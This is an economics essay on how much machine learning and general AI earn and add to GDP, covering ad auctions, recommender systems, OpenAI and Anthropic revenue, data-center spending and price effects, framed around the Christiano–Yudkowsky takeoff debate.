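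Fraud detection shows why the value of machine learning is hard to see. Suppose an online shop makes $20 on a genuine order and loses $80 of goods on a fraudulent one, and 5% of its orders are fraudulent. If it ships everything, it averages $15 per order. Now suppose a model flags a tenth of the orders, half of them fraudulent, and misses no fraud. The shop refuses those orders and makes $20 on each of the rest, or $18 averaged over all orders. Its profit rises by a fifth even though its sales fall.

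Search ranking also earns money indirectly. Google has historically shown ads on about 20% of searches, according to MarketBeat. Good results on the rest earn nothing directly, but they bring people back for the searches that do carry ads.

### One ad auction

Click prediction has a more direct effect on revenue. Suppose a website has room for one ad, and two advertisers offer to pay each time someone clicks on theirs. The website shows the ad with the higher expected revenue, which is the bid multiplied by the predicted click rate. A crude model gives both ads the average rate of 2%, while a better model predicts each ad's true rate.

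| | Shoe shop | Travel agency |
|---|---|---|
| Bid per click | $2 | $1 |
| Click rate, crude model | 2% | 2% |
| Expected revenue per 1,000 showings, crude model | $40 | $20 |
| Click rate, better model | 1% | 3% |
| Expected revenue per 1,000 showings, better model | $20 | $30 |

The crude model predicts that the shoe ad will earn $40, so the website shows it and earns $20. With the better model, the website shows the travel ad and earns $30. Revenue rises by half with the same visitors, ads and bids.

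Many real auctions charge the winner only enough to beat the runner-up. Under that rule, the website's revenue doubles from $10 to $20 per 1,000 showings. But better prediction can also reduce the website's revenue. If both advertisers bid $2, the crude model predicts the same click rate for each, so the winner pays the full $2 per click and the website averages $40. The better model predicts so many more clicks for the travel agency that it can win by paying only 67 cents a click, and the website gets $20. The advertisers still gain, because they get more clicks in total and pay less for them. The website's loss shrinks when many advertisers compete, but the possibility of a loss means that nobody can work out the value of a better model from its accuracy alone.

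### What simpler methods would have earned

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported annual revenue above $400 billion for the first time in its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*. Google uses machine learning in most of its business, but machine learning didn't cause all of that revenue, since newspapers sold ads for centuries without it. Machine learning's contribution is the difference between what a company earns with it and what the company would have earned with a simpler method, so the estimate depends on which simpler method is used for comparison.

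In one of the most careful comparisons, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) studied two million American Netflix users choosing among about 7,000 films and shows. Its statistical model separates how much someone would want to watch a title anyway from the added effect of seeing it recommended. The paper uses this model to estimate viewing under three simpler recommendation systems.

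| Replacement for Netflix's recommender | Estimated change in viewing |
|---|---|
| The method Netflix used about ten years earlier | −4% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

The older method was also machine learning. It inferred people's tastes from patterns in what they and others had watched. It provided about two-thirds of the gain over a list of the most popular titles, and a decade of further work added the rest.

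These are estimates, since Netflix didn't switch its recommender off. The researchers checked their model against a randomized experiment that made some categories more or less prominent, and its predictions of what viewers would switch to matched the results fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86. Most of the researchers worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it. Viewing is also only a rough guide to revenue, because subscribers pay the same fee however much they watch.

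Live experiments elsewhere also found gains, but their size varies widely. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019), a review of earlier work, describes a mobile portal where personalization raised user requests by 50%, worth $15 million a year to one provider. *Economic Recommender Systems* (2023), another review, lists revenue gains as high as 35%. It also notes that most of the live tests lasted less than three weeks, and that some compared a new system with an undisclosed one, so outsiders can't tell how good the old system was. Companies may also be more likely to publish successes than failures.

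A short test can miss slower effects. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) describes a randomized experiment at Spotify in which more personalized recommendations led people to listen more, but to a narrower range of content. The researchers warned that this narrowing could eventually cause users to leave.

Google and Meta together sold roughly $325 billion of advertising in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. If Netflix's percentages applied to them, losing a decade of improvements would have cost them about $13 billion a year, and losing all personalization about $39 billion. Ad sales could easily depend on prediction more than Netflix viewing does. If a third of the two companies' ad sales depended on machine learning, it would have been worth over $100 billion a year to them.

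Even that would overstate what it added to the economy. A company that went back to crude ads would lose customers to its rivals, but if every company did so, advertisers might still spend much of the same money on worse ads. Many clicks also just move a sale from one shop to another. The $325 billion was only about 0.3% of world GDP, so on any of these estimates machine learning in advertising was very profitable but a small part of the economy.

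### Recent gains from larger models

Both companies have since put much larger models into their ad systems, and they report substantial gains. *LLaTTE* (2026) describes a Meta model that raised conversions (purchases, app installations and other actions an advertiser wants) by 4.3% in two of Facebook's main feeds. In its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Meta credited a group of newer models with 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta's Generative Ads Model (GEM)*, then reported 12% higher click rates and 18.9% more conversions across Meta's apps.

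The last pair of figures is hard to interpret. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps* that Meta didn't give the baseline, the period or the method of testing. Adding these gains together would also be wrong, because the reports may count some improvements twice.

A percentage increase in conversions doesn't raise Meta's revenue by the same percentage, either. An advertiser with a fixed budget at first gets more sales for the same money, and Meta gains only if that advertiser or its competitors then bid more. Meta's ad revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $59.4 billion, up 27% on a year earlier. It showed 14% more ads, at an average price 12% higher. Meta attributed the higher price to better-performing ads, the wider economy and exchange rates, and the extra ads to more users, more time spent in its apps and changes in how many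 ads it shows. Better recommendations accounted for much of the increase in time on Instagram, so machine learning probably contributed to both increases, but its share can't be calculated from Meta's figures.

Advertisers who use Google's AI-run campaigns get an average of 15% more conversions, or conversion value, for a similar return on their spending, according to PPC Land. But these advertisers chose to use the campaigns, so they may differ from those who didn't. Google's revenue from search and related products rose by 12% in the third quarter of 2026, to $63.35 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026) breaks the growth in Google's ad business into 8% more paid clicks and a 4% higher cost per click. Google's growth was less than half of Meta's, although both companies were rapidly improving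 their models.

Advertisers spend $75 billion a year through Advantage+, Meta's set of automated advertising tools. They would have spent much of that on Meta's ads anyway, so the figure overstates how much spending the tools added.

### Do these systems count for the gradualists?

Gradualists can point out that AI was earning billions of dollars long before AGI, in a market where regulators rarely blocked its use. A company could try a new ranking model on millions of people without asking permission. Cotra had made a similar point about Google's use of machine learning to manage its own chips. These systems are also evidence against a strong version of the threshold argument, in which AI is nearly useless until it becomes general. A click predictor was worth a great deal even though it couldn't hold a conversation or write a program.

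Yudkowsky never denied that AI could make money in lightly regulated niches. He and Christiano both knew about Google's advertising business when they debated in 2021, so its success before then can't test their predictions about later years. Even $100 billion a year is far below the trillions that Yudkowsky thought his view ruled out.

The systems also fall outside Christiano's own forecast. In 2023 he was counting revenue from general systems whose economic value more than doubles when their computing doubles, though he admitted that people could argue about where to draw the line. Ad models gain much less from scale. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) reports live tests of four models, from 30 million to 320 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The smallest raised revenue by 2.13% and the largest by 4.43%. Making the model almost 11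 times bigger therefore added about 2.3% to revenue, or less than 0.7% for each doubling in size.

For a company with $200 billion in annual ad sales, a 0.7% gain is worth $1.4 billion a year, which explains why large companies keep building bigger ad models. But a revenue increase of under 1% when the model doubles in size falls far short of Christiano's standard. Li and colleagues explain that recommenders had scaled poorly because their data are so varied and keep changing, and they say a new design now gives Meta's ad model a scaling law like that of a language model. Such a law means that performance improves predictably with size, which is a weaker claim than that revenue doubles when the model does.

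The old systems and the new ones are also getting harder to tell apart. Meta now runs every public Reels and Feed post on Instagram through a large language model to determine what it is about, and uses the results to rank posts. In early pilots, language models that helped the ad system identify users' preferences raised one kind of conversion on Instagram by 1%. MarketBeat reports that Google credits its Gemini models with making ads nearly 10% more relevant, in work that included its Discover feed and Maps. The money these general models earn appears as advertising revenue, so adding up sales of AI products misses it. Measuring the cost of running AI instead of its revenue, as Christiano suggests, would capture some of it.

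Which systems to include depends on whose claim is being tested. Yudkowsky's claim covered all AI too weak to get around human institutions, so a test of it should include the older systems. Christiano's dated forecasts were about general models, so comparing them with a total that includes ad revenue would make them look much too low for the wrong reason.

### What including them does to the growth curve

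Including the older systems raises the starting level of AI revenue and slows its proportional growth. Google's search and related revenue, combined with Meta's total revenue ($64.6 billion; Meta, 2026), grew by about 19% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The table combines that rate with the slower end of Christiano's 2023 forecast for general AI. The starting figures for advertising are round numbers chosen only to show the effect.

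| What counts as AI revenue | First year | Three years later | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| General systems only | $1 billion | $10 billion | 115% |
| General systems, plus $40 billion that machine learning adds to ad sales | $41 billion | $77 billion | 24% |
| General systems, plus all $350 billion of ad sales | $351 billion | $600 billion | 20% |

The wider counts look more like the smooth growth Christiano expected, with no industry appearing from almost nothing. But much of that smoothness comes from combining a small, fast-growing business with a large, slower-growing one, so it is weak evidence about whether general AI itself is growing smoothly.

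For a while, the combined total also hides general AI's faster growth. If each part in the table's second row kept growing at the same rate as before, general AI would overtake the older systems in the fourth year after the table ends. By then, growth in the total would have risen from 24% to 64% a year. Someone who watched only the total would see a sudden speed-up, although neither part was growing any faster.

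## How much do AI companies earn, and from what?

General AI systems, the kind behind chatbots, earned almost nothing in 2022. By late 2026, the two leading sellers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were together bringing in revenue at a rate of about $130 billion a year. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and both also sell other companies access to their models.

The early figures are rough. Press reports put OpenAI's revenue at about $28 million in 2022. By the end of 2023, its annualized revenue (a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year) was about $1.6 billion. *Private Company Research Note*, which draws mostly on press figures, puts Anthropic's annualized revenue in January 2024 at $87 million.

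Anthropic's later figures are much more reliable, because it published detailed accounts in a prospectus before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, gives the quarterly totals from those accounts. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come mainly from people who have seen what it tells investors. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) brings together several such reports.

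| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | About $0.4 billion | About $4 billion |
| 2025 | About $13 billion (company forecast) | $4.6 billion | About $18 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | About $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion | About $10 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $18 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion | $27 billion |
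| Latest annualized revenue | About $50 billion (November) | About $80 billion (October) | About $130 billion |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times the $1.4 billion it earned a year earlier. OpenAI's almost tripled, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The two companies' combined revenue passed $10 billion in 2025, within the range of dates Christiano gave in 2023. Their combined revenue for 2026 will be close to $90 billion if both keep earning at their latest rates for the rest of the year.

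Growth has slowed since the summer. Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% from the first quarter to the second, but by 47% from the second to the third. Sacra estimates that its annualized revenue was $65 billion in July and $80 billion at the end of October, which suggests a further slowdown. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). That was about 20% below the company's plans. But two flat months are weak evidence of a lasting stall, because OpenAI's revenue also grew slowly in the second quarter, by 18%, and then grew by almost 50% in the third.

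### Why the same company can have two revenues

When a company is growing quickly, its annualized revenue is much higher than its actual revenue for the year, because annualized revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Anthropic ended 2025 with annualized revenue above $9 billion but took in $4.6 billion during the year. OpenAI expects about $35 billion in revenue for 2026, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* (董, 2026). That forecast is consistent with monthly revenue staying flat in the final quarter. OpenAI took in about $22.4 billion in the first nine months, and three more months at a rate of $50 billion a year would add $12.5 billion, for a total of about $34.9 billion.

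The two companies also count sales through partners differently. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. In September 2026, several news outlets reported OpenAI's annualized revenue as $70 billion because the company had given investors a figure calculated by a method closer to Anthropic's. By that method, OpenAI's revenue was much closer to Anthropic's than it is in the table.

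Critics say Anthropic's method inflates its revenue, and *Private Company Research Note* suggests the net figure could be 25–30% lower. The cloud providers' fees alone don't explain the gap. Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about 16 cents for each dollar of sales through their clouds in 2025, according to a Reuters calculation in 龙 (2026), *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. About 48% of its revenue came through cloud providers in the first half of 2026. If the fee rate stayed the same, subtracting the fees would lower Anthropic's revenue by about 8%.

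### What customers pay for

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay based on how much they use its models. Wallstreetcn's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), an article about the prospectus on a Chinese financial news site, reports revenue of $13.1 billion from usage charges and $3.2 billion from subscriptions in the first half of 2026. The subscriptions include plans for teams and large companies, so individual subscribers provided less than a fifth of revenue. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* puts the share from business customers at roughly 80%.

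These customers have increased their spending quickly. In September 2026, about 11,900 of them had each spent more than $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times what they had spent a year before. This measure leaves out individual subscribers, but if it held for all revenue, which grew about twelvefold, roughly three-quarters of recent sales went to customers Anthropic already had a year earlier.

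Coding accounts for much of the heaviest use. Chatting with a model uses little computing, while an agent that writes a program, runs tests and fixes its own mistakes can work for hours. In the third quarter of 2026, employers on Anthropic's plan for large companies paid an average of less than $75 a month for each person who didn't use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For the top 5% of Claude Code users, they paid about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month. If an engineer costs an employer $200,000 a year, $1,500 a month is 9% of that cost, while $75 a month is less than half a percent.

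OpenAI publishes no comparable breakdown. It told Forlini that its annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was "scaling rapidly", but it gave no dollar amount for either. Advertising could easily make up a larger share of revenue at OpenAI than at Anthropic, whose accounts list only usage charges and subscriptions.

### The Codex forecast

Christiano's 2021 guess implied that Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, would be worth less than $320 million a year in 2026. In a May investment memo, Galileo Research (2026) puts the annualized revenue of Claude Code alone above $2.5 billion, almost eight times as much. A product that earned $10 million in 2021 and doubled its revenue every year would not reach $2.5 billion until 2029. It would have to triple its revenue every year to get there by 2026.

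Christiano's guess was probably off by much more than that. The memo is a secondary source, and its figure may date from February, when Anthropic's total annualized revenue was $14 billion. If Claude Code has only kept its share of the company's revenue since then, it now earns about $14 billion a year, around 45 times the most that would fit Christiano's guess. Revenue from other companies' coding tools would make the gap larger.

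Christiano was closer in expecting Codex to be worth a modest amount compared with the research that went into it. No small project suddenly produced a business a hundred times its size. Anthropic's spending has stayed on the same scale as its revenue. In the first half of 2026, its computing costs for research and serving customers were 55% of its revenue.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also considered betting on whether income from Codex would follow a smooth exponential or look "jumpier". Anthropic's total revenue has been jumpy, growing by about 48% in the last quarter of 2025 and then by 132%, 144% and 47% in the next three quarters. Doubling every year would mean growing by about 19% a quarter. Some of the jumpiness may come from customers moving between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew by about 76% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. That is steadier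 than Anthropic's growth alone, but still far faster than Christiano guessed for coding tools.

### Other sellers and double counting

The $130 billion leaves out a lot of revenue from general AI. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell it as part of cloud computing, office software and other products, so their AI revenue is hard to separate from the rest. Their cloud sales also overlap with the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

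Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through Amazon's cloud. Anthropic records $100 of revenue, pays Amazon a fee of about $16 and, at its average rate for the first half of 2026, spends about $55 on computing. Adding up all the companies' sales gives about $171, although the customer paid only $100. The total rises further if the computing company uses part of its $55 to buy chips from a firm such as Nvidia. OpenAI's revenue overlaps less with its partners' revenue because OpenAI excludes their share of some sales.

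Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). If any of them build Claude into their own products, their sales and Anthropic's include some of the same money.

Chinese developers' revenue is harder to measure because many of them release their models openly, so other companies can run them without paying the developer. In the United States, these models still have a low share of use. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve Board economists, cites a March survey in which fewer than 6% of consumers who used AI used open models. In another dataset, less than 6% of businesses used the platforms associated with them. Open models have made large recent gains on services popular with technically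 skilled users, but those gains may bring their developers little money. None of this evidence covers sales inside China.

### A tenth of one percent

OpenAI and Anthropic together bring in revenue at a rate of $130 billion a year, about 0.10% of the IMF's projected world GDP for 2026. Their actual revenue for the year will be closer to 0.07%. Their value added is smaller than their revenue because it excludes what they buy from other companies. In the second quarter, Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully 2026). Its value added was therefore at most about $6 billion, and probably less after its other purchases.

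OpenAI's value added, which is its sales minus its purchases from other companies, was probably negative. Excluding stock compensation, its third-quarter costs exceeded its revenue by $10.9 billion, so unless it paid more than that in wages, it bought more from other companies than it sold. National accountants treat some research as investment, which would raise OpenAI's value added. Its suppliers' value added also counts toward GDP, regardless of who pays them.

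Relative to the world economy, OpenAI and Anthropic together took in nearly as much about four years after ChatGPT's release as Apple did from the iPhone about four years after its launch. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in the year to September 2026 the two companies took in roughly $60 billion, or 0.05% of world product, assuming that OpenAI earned about $5 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Apple began selling the iPhone in 2007 and took in about $47 billion from it in the year to September 2011, or 0.06% of world product at the time. Other manufacturers together were also selling many more smartphones than Apple.

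AI is growing faster, however. iPhone sales nearly doubled in that fourth year, while OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about five times what it had been a year earlier. But Apple made large profits on the iPhone, whereas the AI companies have mostly lost money. Cloud computing started far more slowly than the iPhone or AI. Amazon launched its cloud business in 2006 and still took in less than $5 billion from it in 2014.

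### Who covers the losses

Anthropic is close to breaking even on its operations. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), its computing cost about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of it a year later. Anthropic had committed to much of that computing in advance, so its costs rose less than its revenue. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

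Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. The company had borrowed money through notes that investors could exchange for shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in that half-year.

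OpenAI depends much more on investors. Its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, although the loss shrank as a share of revenue. Forlini reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026. Revenue of about $35 billion would cover less than half of its spending.

Much of the money OpenAI pays its suppliers comes from investors betting on future sales, which matters when counting the suppliers' revenue. Some investors in AI companies are also suppliers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, sell it computing, distribute its models and compete with it. If Amazon invested $1 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spent the same $1 billion on Amazon's cloud, Amazon would report $1 billion of sales even though no outside customer had paid for AI.

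Competitors also buy from one another. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, according to InterCapital. Either side can end that contract with 90 days' notice. But Tully counts $630 billion of computing contracts in the October prospectus, and Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of them by value. If its customers cut back, its costs would fall much less than its revenue.

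### When revenue misstates value

Revenue can grow more slowly than the amount of useful work AI does because AI keeps getting cheaper. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs customers 40% less per task than Opus 5, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). A customer who switched would have to run 67% more tasks to spend the same amount. OpenAI has also cut prices aggressively, so its customers could be getting more done in November than in September even though its revenue stayed flat. Yudkowsky had warned of a similar gap between coding tools' revenue and their value.

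Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. If companies passed all of those savings on to customers, the same spending would buy three times as much AI work a year later.

Free use brings in no revenue. Anthropic records the cost of serving free users as a sales and marketing expense because it hopes some of them will later pay or persuade their employers to. Anthropic says customers want more computing than it can supply, so it could probably have sold more at the same prices.

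Revenue can also overstate value. When a company sells AI for less than it costs to provide, customers may buy it for jobs that wouldn't be worthwhile at full price. OpenAI's losses don't show how common this is, because they include research on future models as well as the cost of serving current customers. Anthropic's operating losses are smaller, which makes it less likely that it subsidizes customers heavily, at least on average.

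Some spending is experimental, and managers may pay for a year of AI before finding out whether it helps. Morningstar's analyst called Anthropic's revenue repeatable "but not necessarily contractual", and most of its large customers can cut their spending at any time. But a company running a disappointing trial would be unlikely to increase its spending ninefold. The growth among existing customers suggests many believe the tools are worth the money, though they could still be wrong. Anthropic may also lose some revenue by enforcing its usage rules, since it estimated that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking them.

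## How large is the spending on chips and data centers, and what does it add to GDP?

Four companies that build data centers, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, together spent over $210 billion on chips, buildings and other long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. At that rate they would spend about $840 billion a year, more than six times the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the spending figures from the companies' quarterly results, along with each company's forecast for 2026.

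| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Change in a year | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | About $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | +114% | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft (the total minus the other three) | About $45 billion | About +30% | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $135–145 billion |
| Together | Over $210 billion | +84% | $720–740 billion |

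Forecast spending for the year equals 2.2–2.3% of US GDP, or about 0.6% of world GDP. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) gives a similar total, nearly three times the level of two years earlier.

Some of this money has little to do with AI. Amazon, for example, also builds warehouses. Servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025, according to *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve Board staff. The four companies also build outside the United States. But the total leaves out smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI. Morgan Stanley's forecast, which includes them, is $946 billion for 2026 and $1.66 trillion for 2027, according to *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese financial news article.

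US telecoms companies' capital spending peaked at roughly 1.2% of GDP in 2000, so the four companies are spending nearly twice as large a share. British railway building peaked at about 7% of GDP in 1847, three times the four companies' share. If Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2027 is right, AI spending will reach about 5% of US GDP, closer to the railway peak than to the telecoms peak. But less of each dollar adds to domestic GDP than it did with Britain's railways, because foreign factories make much of what goes into an American data center, while British workers and ironmakers did most of the work on the railways.

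### From a server to GDP

National accountants count a new server as investment, then subtract the share of its value that came from abroad. Suppose an American cloud company buys a server for $100. Foreign factories made $70 worth of its parts, and American firms earned the other $30 by designing, assembling and installing it. Investment rises by $100, imports rise by $70, and GDP rises by $30. The subtraction removes the $70 of foreign work included in the investment figure, so the imported parts don't themselves reduce GDP.

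The same holds if the parts arrive in one quarter and the company installs the server in the next. In the first quarter, imports and inventories both rise by $70, so the two cancel out in GDP. In the second, inventories fall by $70 and investment rises by $100, so GDP again rises by $30.

Spending on chips and data centers adds to GDP growth only when it rises, however high it already is. If a company buys 10 servers in the first year, 15 in each of the next two and 10 in the fourth, its purchases add to growth in the second year, add nothing in the third and reduce growth in the fourth.

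| Year | Investment | Imports | Contribution to GDP | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $700 | $300 | |
| 2 | $1,500 | $1,050 | $450 | +$150 |
| 3 | $1,500 | $1,050 | $450 | $0 |
| 4 | $1,000 | $700 | $300 | −$150 |

In the third year, the company's spending stays at its peak, so it adds nothing to GDP growth. In the fourth, the company buys only as many servers as in the first, and the drop in spending lowers growth.

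AI spending could soon reach a record while adding much less to growth than the year before. Morgan Stanley expects AI capital spending to rise by about $710 billion in 2027 but by only $110 billion in 2028, to $1.77 trillion. Its contribution to growth in 2028 would then be about a sixth of what it was in 2027. Spending could even be flat in the last quarter of 2026. The four largest companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so their forecasts for the year leave $205–225 billion for the final three months, about what they spent in the previous three. But Google's and Meta's own forecasts imply large increases, so the total may well be higher.

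### Near zero or a third?

The boom is easy to see in the investment figures. Business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, according to the government's first estimate (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, or about 8% in three months (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Software investment grew at a 9.6% rate.

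Economists disagree about how much the spending on chips and data centers added to GDP. The lowest estimate, from analysts at the firm Euler, appears in Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ* (2026), a Russian newspaper article. The economist Menzie Chinn made another in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), and Soto and colleagues made a third. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) describes the highest, from the forecasting firm Oxford Economics.

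| Estimate | What it counts | AI's contribution to US growth |
|---|---|---|
| Euler, in Kommersant | Imports of chips, computers and telecoms equipment | −1.5 percentage points (third quarter of 2026) |
| Chinn, in Econbrowser | Investment in computers and software, minus imports of computers and chips | About zero (third quarter of 2026) |
| Soto and colleagues | Investment in software, computers, data centers and power facilities, minus part of computer imports | Meaningful, but varies a lot by quarter (2025 to early 2026) |
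| Oxford Economics, in PYMNTS | Technology spending, construction, and consumer spending by people whose shares have risen | About a third of all growth (reported in August 2026) |

Most of the disagreement comes from what people count, as the $100 server example shows. Counting only the investment gives +$100, counting only the import gives −$70, and counting both gives +$30. Imported equipment also appears in GDP as investment or inventories, so Kommersant was wrong to conclude from the import figure that AI investment is holding back American growth.

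Chinn counts both investment and imports, but his import figure includes items that his investment figure leaves out, such as home computers and chips used in cars. If importers stockpiled chips, the imports would immediately lower his estimate, while the matching rise in inventories would be counted elsewhere in GDP. He also leaves out the construction of data centers and power stations, most of which is American work. Soto and colleagues include construction, and they count only a share of computer imports to allow for consumer purchases. But their power category includes some electrical investment unrelated to AI.

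A net contribution of zero is therefore believable for a single quarter but unlikely to last. Carollo and colleagues estimate that about half of data center spending goes on imports, so over a few years the other half should show up in GDP. The four largest companies' annual spending rose from about $250 billion in 2024 to about $730 billion in 2026, an increase of about $240 billion a year. If half of that increase went to American producers, it added a little under 0.4 percentage points a year to US growth. This rough estimate is probably somewhat too high, because some of the spending was abroad and some of the increase came from higher prices, but it is close to the 0.4 points that Oxford Economics forecast from AI investment early in 2026.

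If the economy is growing by 2.5% a year, 0.4 points is about a sixth of that growth. The stock market could account for most of the gap between a sixth and a third. Consumer spending grew at a 3.8% rate in the third quarter, which Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, attributes to rising share prices. This effect is real, but it depends on what investors expect of AI rather than on anything AI has done.

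All these estimates also leave out what the money and workers would have done otherwise, so we can't assume that without AI the economy would have lost the whole contribution. "You can't just take out AI and leave everything else unchanged," the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli said, according to PYMNTS. Housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3% in the third quarter and has fallen in six of the last seven. Investment in buildings other than data centers has been falling since early 2025, Baker writes, and companies in some regions can't find construction workers. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), data center investment is pushing interest rates up, but weaker housing investment is offsetting this for now. High mortgage rates and deportations also hurt construction, so AI isn't responsible for all of the decline.

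The world figure matters more than the American one for the dispute about takeoff. World product has no imports to subtract, so a chip made in Taiwan counts in full. The four companies' extra $240 billion a year comes to about 0.2% of world product, before allowing for higher prices and the other investment it displaced, while the doubling test requires growth of 19% a year.

### What happened to prices

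Chip factories take years to build, so when AI companies rushed to buy memory chips, prices rose. According to *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat* (Rugaber, 2026), some memory chips will cost as much as 400% more at the end of 2026 than in 2024. Power equipment is also scarce, and buyers of some gas turbines now wait more than five years instead of two.

These increases have reached consumers. Carollo and colleagues found that prices in a category covering video, audio and computing equipment rose by almost 8% in the year to March 2026, after falling by about 3% a year over the previous three years. Software contributed too, perhaps because companies are charging for new AI features. These effects raised headline inflation, though the economists consider the increase limited so far. Austan Goolsbee, head of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, blamed the data center boom for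 part of an inflation rate he found worrying, according to CBS News' *AI is fueling "disturbingly high" inflation, Chicago Fed president says* (2026). However, the BEA's index of consumer prices rose at an annual rate of only 2.1% in the third quarter.

Kay, Kilian and Taylor (2026), in *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation*, estimate that data centers will add between 0.04 and 0.13 percentage points to annual inflation in 2030 by raising electricity prices.

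Spending is also growing faster than the amount of equipment companies are getting, because prices are rising. Baker reports that prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. If prices had risen that fast for a whole year, 84% more spending would have bought only 63% more equipment.

A dollar of computing buys more AI than it used to. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that US spending on AI computing grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while the amount of computing grew by over 200%. After adjusting for better models and algorithms, it estimates that AI output grew by over 2,000% a year. By that measure, each dollar bought roughly nine times as much AI as a year earlier. Any estimate of AI's real growth therefore depends heavily on whether it measures spending, computing or AI output.

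Christiano expected something like this shortage. He told Yudkowsky in 2021 that before takeoff, chip manufacturing would expand massively and buyers would bid up input prices "crazily". Memory chip prices have risen that sharply, in some cases to five times their 2024 level, but input prices in general have not. Yudkowsky accepted at the time that spending on this scale could raise world GDP by hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so the boom contradicts him less than it might seem to.

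Christiano was less right about steel, which he thought would stay flat while new factories made computers. Semafor's *AI investment increasingly shapes global economy* (2026) describes US steel demand growing quickly, partly because of data center spending. But this is only weak evidence against his prediction, which was about production, probably worldwide, rather than US demand.

### The Nvidia forecast

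Christiano's predictions about Nvidia were less accurate. He had expected competitors to shrink its tenfold markup, and its shares to lag behind those of other companies that benefit from AI.

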